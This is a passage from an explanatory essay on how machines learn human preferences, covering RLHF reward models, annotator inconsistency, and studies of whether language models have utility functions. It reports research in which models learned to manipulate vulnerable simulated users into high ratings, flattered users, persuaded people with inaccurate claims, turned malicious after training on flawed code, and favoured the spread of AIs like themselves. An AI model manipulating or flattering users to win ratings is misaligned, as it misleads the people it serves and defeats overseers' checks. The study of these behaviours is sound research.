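Requiring β to be positive rules out the anti-rational diner, but it can lead a machine to mistake a person's repeated error for a preference. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, when they chose in the late afternoon and were presumably hungrier. Suppose a worker picks the Mars bar 80% of the time in the late afternoon and 20% of the time after lunch. A machine trained only on his late-afternoon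 choices would infer that he prefers Mars bars, and more of those choices would make it more confident. If it were trained on equal numbers of late-afternoon and after-lunch choices, it would infer that he is indifferent.

A machine could do better at learning preferences with a model of particular biases. A man who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him gives useful evidence, because simply treating him as rational but prone to random mistakes doesn't explain why he would go out of his way to avoid wine that he would choose to drink once inside. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built programs that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. But a program like this will misjudge the preferences of anyone whose bias it doesn't model.

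Another approach is to start with choices where the person's goal is obvious. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin suggest assuming that people betting on coin tosses want more money. If someone bets heavily on tails after a run of heads, an economist can infer that she believes tails is due, and work out how she would bet if she knew the coin was fair. A machine could similarly learn what mistakes someone makes in a game she is trying to win, and look for the same mistakes elsewhere. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistake when choosing a job as when playing chess.

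Evidence other than choices can also help reveal what someone wants. If the diner smiles at her celeriac and pushes her turnip away, few people would call her anti-rational. But a machine could reach the same judgement only by assuming that people smile at what they like.

### Turning comparisons into a reward model

Developers of language models, which generate text, mostly ask people to judge the results instead of watching how they live. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to predict these choices. A common rule is

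probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 75% of annotators choose A over B, A should score about 1.1 points higher, since e^1.1 is about 3, the ratio of A choices to B choices. The rule relating scores to choices is the Boltzmann one with β set to 1, so it assumes that annotators tend to choose what they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

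The same 1.1 points could come from different groups of annotators. Every annotator might weakly prefer A and choose it three times out of four. Three quarters might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Or half might always choose A while the other half have no preference and choose at random, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A developer might want to serve these groups differently, but the reward model doesn't show which one produced the data.

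Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before working out how to combine them. They divide annotators' responses into four types. Non-attitudes are answers from people with no view on the matter. Annotators form constructed preferences on the spot. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the procedure, such as a confusing task. Genuine preferences are the fourth type, although they may not yet be firm.

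The researchers looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, and PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers counted this as a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people little to have a view about. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

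The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These figures don't show how common each type is overall, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also used the content of an exchange to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that content predicts the type is partly true by definition.

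PluriHarms compared each annotator's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 71% of these pairs were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that the average rating shifted by 13.2 points, but in their analysis that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

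Removing inconsistent annotators might not make the labels more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 may look consistent partly because her ratings have little room to vary. Inconsistent annotators may also hold more permissive values but apply them unevenly, in which case removing the annotators would remove those values from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way produces better reward models.

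They concede that many preferences are real, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. They suggest looking for preferences that stay the same over time and under different wordings, fit with a person's related attitudes, and predict what she does. These tests can't catch every problem. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developers meant "emotionally supportive".

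Defenders of the standard method reply that errors average out over many annotators and that better statistical models can handle the rest. Averaging works for the coin-tossers in the example, who shrink the gap between A and B without reversing it. It doesn't work for errors that lean one way, as the inconsistency in PluriHarms seems to. A statistical model could correct for this bias only if its designers knew how annotators would have answered without it.

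### When the machine changes what people want

A machine that acts on what it has learned about people's preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), extend the usual model of a decision problem to cover this by replacing the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's present outlook and the machine's actions can alter it. The same event can then be good by one outlook and bad by another.

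Suppose a reader values an evening with long articles at 5 and an evening with short video clips at 3. After a few months of clips, she would value clips at 8 and articles at 1. A machine that maximises her satisfaction, as she rates it at each moment, will show her clips until her tastes change, because she will then rate her evenings at 8 instead of 5. A machine that follows her present tastes will keep showing her articles, but it would also steer her away from a music class that would change her tastes in a way she might later be glad of. A machine that avoided influencing her could hardly do anything, since even the articles may change her mind.

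Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the best behaviour in such cases and found that each either risks encouraging influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine is manipulating someone if it pushes her into situations where she chooses badly by her own reward function. That would cover a machine that wore her down until she bought something she didn't want, but not the case of the reader, who chooses well by her new tastes.

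Later studies suggest that this is a practical problem. In 2025, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues presented experiments that trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated users, but developers who checked only average behaviour could easily miss this pattern.

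In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the model again. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the responses that had changed people's minds.

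In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They looked for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by telling users whom to cut out of their lives. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for such harm. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's values had changed.

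Political opinions can change too. In a study published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the change in opinion remained. Someone who learned a relevant fact from a model may have changed only a derived preference, so the result doesn't show that fundamental preferences changed. But the models that persuaded people most also tended to be less accurate, so some people probably changed their minds because of false claims.

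### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number leaves out much of that reasoning. They propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For example, a student may prefer to hear that her essay is brilliant, but a good writing assistant would tell her that the argument fails in the third paragraph. The standard would stay the same even if months of flattery had made her want more of it.

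People who favour learning from preferences can reply that someone has to decide what a good assistant is. If the user doesn't, the result may be the paternalism that purification was meant to avoid. Bernheim starts from the view that each person is the best judge of her own well-being once she understands the facts. The student may know that harsh criticism makes her give up.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes another way to address the risk of learning the wrong preferences, which is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. This is safer than confidently maximising a mistaken reward, but the machine still has to interpret what people tell it. If it thought they might be anti-rational, it could take an order to stop as a sign that they wanted it to carry on.

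The problem of measurement also applies to standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it affects any human judgement that developers treat as the truth, including the written principles some of them use to train models. Some standards also depend on preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions, using methods that need less time and computing power when these are limited. It assumes that such agreements aim at mutual benefit, which it defines in terms of people's preferences or welfare, so a system would still need to know something about what each party wants.

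Agreed standards may still be easier to apply than overall preferences. Deciding whether a reply contains a false statement is a narrower task than deciding which of two replies is better overall. Researchers could test this by having the same annotators do both tasks twice, a month apart, with the wording changed. If their judgements about whether replies met the standards were much more stable than their preferences, that would support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, at least for those standards.

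### What a designer should model

A designer's choice of model depends on where she thinks preferences come from:

| Source of preferences | What to model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | One utility function, plus the person's beliefs and errors | Her choices agree across wordings once she knows the facts |
| Discovered | A stable taste, plus her uncertain estimate of it | People with different first impressions reach the rankings their own tastes predict |
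| Constructed | How the question and the setting produce an answer | Similar people stay apart after practice if they started with different questions |
| Chosen | Her reasons, and the values she wants to have | Her preferences change in ways she planned and still endorses |
| Set by evolution | Inborn rewards, and the learning that builds on them | Responses appear before any relevant experience, as with the salt-deprived rats |

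These models would lead a machine to behave differently. If people discover their tastes, a helpful machine should offer them small samples of things they haven't tried. If they construct their preferences, the way it asks will influence the answer, so it should ask in more than one way and leave the decision open when the answers conflict. If they choose their values, it should consider what they say they are trying to become, even when they behave otherwise. A machine may need several of these models for one person, who could have an inborn liking for sweetness, a settled taste in music and no view about greetings from chatbots.

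A designer could test some of this directly by randomly giving new users either a blunt writing assistant or a gentle one for three months, then letting everyone try both and choose, with neither as the default. If both groups chose alike, that would suggest their tastes didn't depend on which assistant they had started with. If each group preferred the one it was used to, and still did months later, the assistants would probably have shaped what people wanted. Either way, she would be assuming that people mostly choose what they like, which their choices alone couldn't prove.

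## Whether AI systems have utility functions, and where these come from

Researchers can ask a language model the same question for the first time repeatedly, whereas the celeriac eater could taste celeriac for the first time only once. A model stores what it learned in training as weights, billions of numbers that normally stay the same while people use it. If a researcher asks it to choose between two outcomes and then opens a new conversation, the model keeps nothing from the first one. Researchers can also measure and alter what happens inside the model as it chooses. They have run many such experiments since 2025, and they disagree about whether the results show that models have utility functions.

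### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

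They then fitted a formula based on work the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a spread of σ, and that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and property rights for AIs have an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best fit all the model's choices.

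Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much more someone values one outcome than another by offering lotteries. Thurstone's formula measures this by how often the person's choice between the two outcomes changes, which can give a different answer. If someone always takes $101 over $100 and always takes $1 million over $100, those choices alone don't show that the difference in value is bigger in the second case.

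Researchers usually test how well a utility function fits a model's choices by using it to predict choices they held back. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about policies and about whose lives to save, and correctly predicted 94% of the held-back choices on average.

A fit this good shows that one scale summarises the model's answers, but not that the scale measures what the model values. If researchers asked which of two cities was larger, a well-informed model's answers would also fit the formula, but they would not be preferences. The fit also does not show what produces the answers. In a Future of Life Institute article, the researcher Kaj Sotala says that utility functions "describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior".

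### Coherence that rises with scale

Mazeika and colleagues collected 23 models' choices among 500 outcomes. The more capable models had firmer preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%.

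The larger models' choices also looked more like those of an agent that maximises expected utility. The utility implied by their choices about a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and they compare this activity to the dopamine recordings from Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys.

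Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger, without anyone designing them. Some of the values were alarming. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny favouring any country if asked directly.

They calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to choices about saving N lives in each country. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. An error of up to 0.3 in that difference could put the rate anywhere from about 7 to 13, so a small error in the fitted utilities can change the exchange rate substantially.

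The rise in coherence is easier to accept than the conclusion about values. A more capable model interprets the descriptions more accurately, so its answers should become more consistent whether they reflect its own values or its prediction of what a helpful assistant would say.

### The same model in different writing tasks

The fitted utilities changed little when Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions or translated them into other languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the models' task. Five models chose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The models could reason for a few hundred words before answering. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices, some about countries and the rest about 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues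 used.

The ranking of the 50 outcomes was broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were largest for animal welfare, human lives and the model's own survival. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it was writing for Reddit or a newspaper.

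Ratios between utilities changed more than ranks did. Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 4 and 2 in a news article, and 5 and 1 in a Reddit post, with "no change" set at zero in both. A ranks above B in both contexts, but the ratio of their utilities rises from 2 to 5. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

This figure exaggerates the usual difference between two contexts because it compares the highest and lowest of five. Noise alone would make the highest measurement exceed the lowest. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Both figures are ratios of utility, not numbers of lives, so we can't compare them directly with the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o.

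But noise doesn't explain everything. In the country questions, the writing task significantly changed the choices of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model picked its words.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Greater capability may therefore make a model more consistent within one context but less consistent between contexts, though five models are too few to establish this. The condition with no writing task was one of the most unusual, so there is no special reason to treat a model's answer to a question asked on its own as its real preference.

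Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user expected. Similarly, a ghostwriter can praise different things for a tabloid and a charity without changing her own opinions.

### Several rankings in one model

A model could also switch between rankings when the context stays the same. Suppose it has three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and uses one at random for each question. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Each ranking is coherent, but together they produce a cycle, as they can when three people vote.

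Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven models. They asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and option order stayed the same. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

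The researchers then fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices. The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and it did much better for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The rule assumes that the noise is the same for every option, but the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets it vary. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.6, 0.6 and 4. The model would choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. These rates break the rule even though the average utilities give a single ranking. The cycle about the athlete is stronger evidence, because in Thurstone's formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

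Chawla and colleagues also found that some models had only one ranking for a given set of options. Gemma 4 31B had one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. Its choices in the dilemmas still broke the rule, so multiple rankings can't explain every violation. Some models also had several rankings for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Having several rankings may therefore reflect confused knowledge as well as competing values.

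### What each reading predicts

When a model has to answer with a single letter, it computes a score for each permitted answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that the differences between these scores completely determine how the model ranks the options. The software usually turns the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, then draws the answer at random. The model therefore computes every answer afresh, from weights that existed before the question. Researchers can all accept this and still disagree about how much of a ranking the weights contain before anyone asks. The main readings make different predictions:

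| Reading | When the context changes | When the earlier questions change | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored function, measured with noise | Rankings and ratios stay the same, apart from random error | Answers stay the same | One signal predicts choices everywhere |
| Several functions, depending on context | Each context has its own coherent ranking, which returns whenever the context does | Answers stay the same within a context | The signal for the same option changes with the context |
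| Answers made during elicitation | Irrelevant details move the answers | Later answers fit whatever the model happened to say first | No signal for an option's value is stable enough to predict choices in new questions |

Someone who thinks an AI system has a single utility function could count a life saved in a Reddit post and a life saved in a news article as different outcomes. As with Stigler and Becker's consumption capital, this explains nothing unless something limits how much the context can affect utility.

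The stable broad rankings could reflect a single utility function, but the shifting ratios could reflect several. Other experiments support the view that models construct their answers when asked. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, but that could be a good reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, and it is harder to see why the payment method should matter.

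One model may also have both stable and unstable preferences. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, had six models plan stories by choosing from 200 possible requirements. The models chose requirements about style most often, whatever their instructions. When the instructions called for creativity, the models chose 36% more requirements about setting and 29% fewer about character.

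Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the cause of such choices inside two models. They found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks a model would choose, including tasks on new topics. In Gemma 3 27B, they then strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for the other. The model's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they strengthened the pattern for. Stauffer and colleagues only recorded their monkeys' neurons, whereas this experiment changed the model's choices by changing its internal activity. It is some of the best evidence that a model can have something like a substantive utility.

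But the utilities depended on which character the model was playing. The signal was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when the model played a helpful assistant, and this reversed when the researchers told it to play an evil character. A detector trained only on the assistant still predicted some of the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' preferences were slightly opposed. The characters therefore seem to value different things through a partly shared mechanism. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of further preferences that stayed the same across characters.

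This fits best with the model having several utility functions that depend on context, and it resembles Beck's idea that a preference is a mechanism for producing choices. The mechanism exists before the question is asked, but the model may not rank two tasks until it is asked to compare them.

### What models say and what they do

Economists contrast revealed preferences with stated preferences, the ones people report. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the two by asking models about general principles and then giving them specific cases. For example, a model might be asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then to choose whether a car should swerve. Small changes to a case often reversed the choice.

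Some of these reversals may not be inconsistencies. For example, one general question was whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner. The model then had to choose a partner as "Peter", who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year. A model could believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose money.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which models first say which of two values matters more and then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. A chosen action counts as a win for every value that supports it, so the score can't show which of those values influenced the choice.

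Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated a model's preferences from its beliefs. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, then separately asked for a diagnosis. Suppose a model's stated weights make missing a disease four times as bad as a false alarm. If it must either diagnose the disease or rule it out, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it does so only above 50%, its choices treat the two errors as equally bad. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but all of the models were poor at describing the weights their decisions gave to each error. Telling a model which weights to use didn't reliably make its decisions follow them.

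*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in standard preference questionnaires, models appeared to give a lot of weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment. Their choices in strategic games implied that they gave less weight to both.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models begin the tasks they chose, rather than only make hypothetical choices. The models were more likely to pick the shorter of two versions when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't want to hear. They also preferred "leisure" questions, which call for the kind of text models write when they can write anything. But an AI wrote these questions, and the models preferred well-written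 questions in general, so style may explain part of this last preference.

More capable models again had fewer cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured the first or second option, this trend weakened for Quora questions and was no longer significant for workplace tasks.

Doing a task is more of a commitment than naming it, but it isn't clear that a model gives anything up by doing it. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told models that if their essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for. They preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

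The models could do better when the prompt gave them a reason. When it stressed the importance of doing well, their work won 76.8% of the time. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work done with no sponsor. The harmful offers affected their work, so the models weren't simply ignoring the consequences. This counts against two replies a defender of stored preferences could make, that a professional writes equally well for any client and that the models didn't believe in the sponsor.

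Fitted preferences predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

Developers have begun to measure preferences too. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on task preferences. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of that section, reports that the company compared models' choices among 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview was the first of the tested models to show a significant preference for tasks that required it to act independently.

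### Which stage of training produces the preferences

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, it first learns to imitate example answers. Developers then adjust it, often using a reward model, towards answers that people or other models rate more highly.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining matters most, because larger models had more similar utilities and had learned from overlapping text. But developers also post-train their models for similar purposes, which could produce the same similarity. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found much less agreement when models estimated where travellers would fly. Even Llama models of different sizes rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations. However, the models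 were guessing what other people would choose, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own choices.

The best way to find where a model's values come from is to measure the same model before and after each training stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) did this for part of post-training. Imitating example answers largely set a model's stances on disputed topics, and later training on preferred answers barely changed them with any of the three methods tested. Training on answers that differed more in their values than those in the two popular datasets used might have had more effect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) sets out a broader comparison, covering all eight combinations of two starting models, two datasets and two training methods. Its starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so it can't show what pretraining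 alone contributed.

Later training can still change a model's behaviour greatly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the examples included a legitimate reason for wanting the code, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would write the code, as well as how to write it.

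Some developers train for character directly. In 2024 Anthropic said it had Claude write several answers to a message and rank them by how well they fit a list of traits, then used the rankings for further training. Gilg and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to play different characters, and again found that the characters shared part of their mechanism for valuing tasks.

All these results would make sense if pretraining taught a model to imitate many characters with different preferences, and post-training made one of them the default. Post-training would then select most of the assistant's preferences from those the model could already imitate, though it could also create new ones. To tell which preferences were selected and which were created, researchers would need to test the pretrained model with prompts that bring out its range of characters.

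### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people ended up wanting things like food and comfort. Some AI researchers expect training to have a similar result, with developers rewarding one thing and getting a model with a different goal. Wang and colleagues' results look like examples. Developers train models to do tedious work, but the models choose the shorter version of a task when they can.

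Training an AI system is less like evolution than it looks. Natural selection could act only on genes, which in Turner's view can't specify most human values. Training isn't limited in this way, because an algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly after each batch of examples, in a direction that should improve the model's output. This is closer to a baby learning to reach for juice than to the evolution of a taste for sugar.

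Evolution also has no counterpart to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate people who already have preferences. People often write about how boring it is to sort lists, so a model could pick up an aversion to tedium from its training text, without any reward. If so, the aversion should already be present in a pretrained model, and removing complaints about boring work from the text should weaken it. If the aversion is instead a by-product of reward, it should appear or grow in post-training. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to pretrained versions of their models.

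Competition between models may resemble natural selection more closely than training does, because companies keep developing the models people want to use and drop the others. Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread. They call the study preliminary, and it doesn't show that competition produced this preference. Models could have learned it from stories about AIs that want to survive.

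### Tests that could tell the readings apart

Researchers know little about whether a model's preferences survive reflection. Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason before choosing and still found differences between contexts. But the models reasoned within one context at a time, such as a Reddit post, and didn't reconsider answers they had given in another, such as a news article. *Section 5*, another part of the outside summary, says that Mythos Preview's answers about itself were harder to sway than those of earlier models. But a model could seem harder to sway just because it has become better at tests, a worry Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises about a later Claude model in *Claude Opus 5*.

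Researchers could run a better test with many identical copies of a model. They could start each copy with different questions, show it where its answers conflict, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer did with students, and let it revise them. If the model has one stored function, all the copies should reach the same ranking. If it has several, only copies working in the same context should agree. If it makes up its answers, each copy should make its later answers consistent with whatever it happened to say first, as the business students did when pricing keyboards.

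Researchers could also test how much models will give up to get what they prefer. Suppose a model has 100 steps to finish a job it ranks highly, and can give up some of them to swap a tedious side task for a creative one. Researchers could estimate how much it values each step from its choices between shorter jobs, and the fitted utilities might then predict that it would give up eight steps for the swap but not twelve. If it gave up about that many in news writing, programming and customer service, the utility function would do more than summarise answers to a questionnaire. If the number varied between jobs but stayed the same each time a job was repeated, that would suggest the model has several utility functions. If the number depended mainly on whether researchers first proposed two steps or twenty, the model would probably be constructing its preference when asked.
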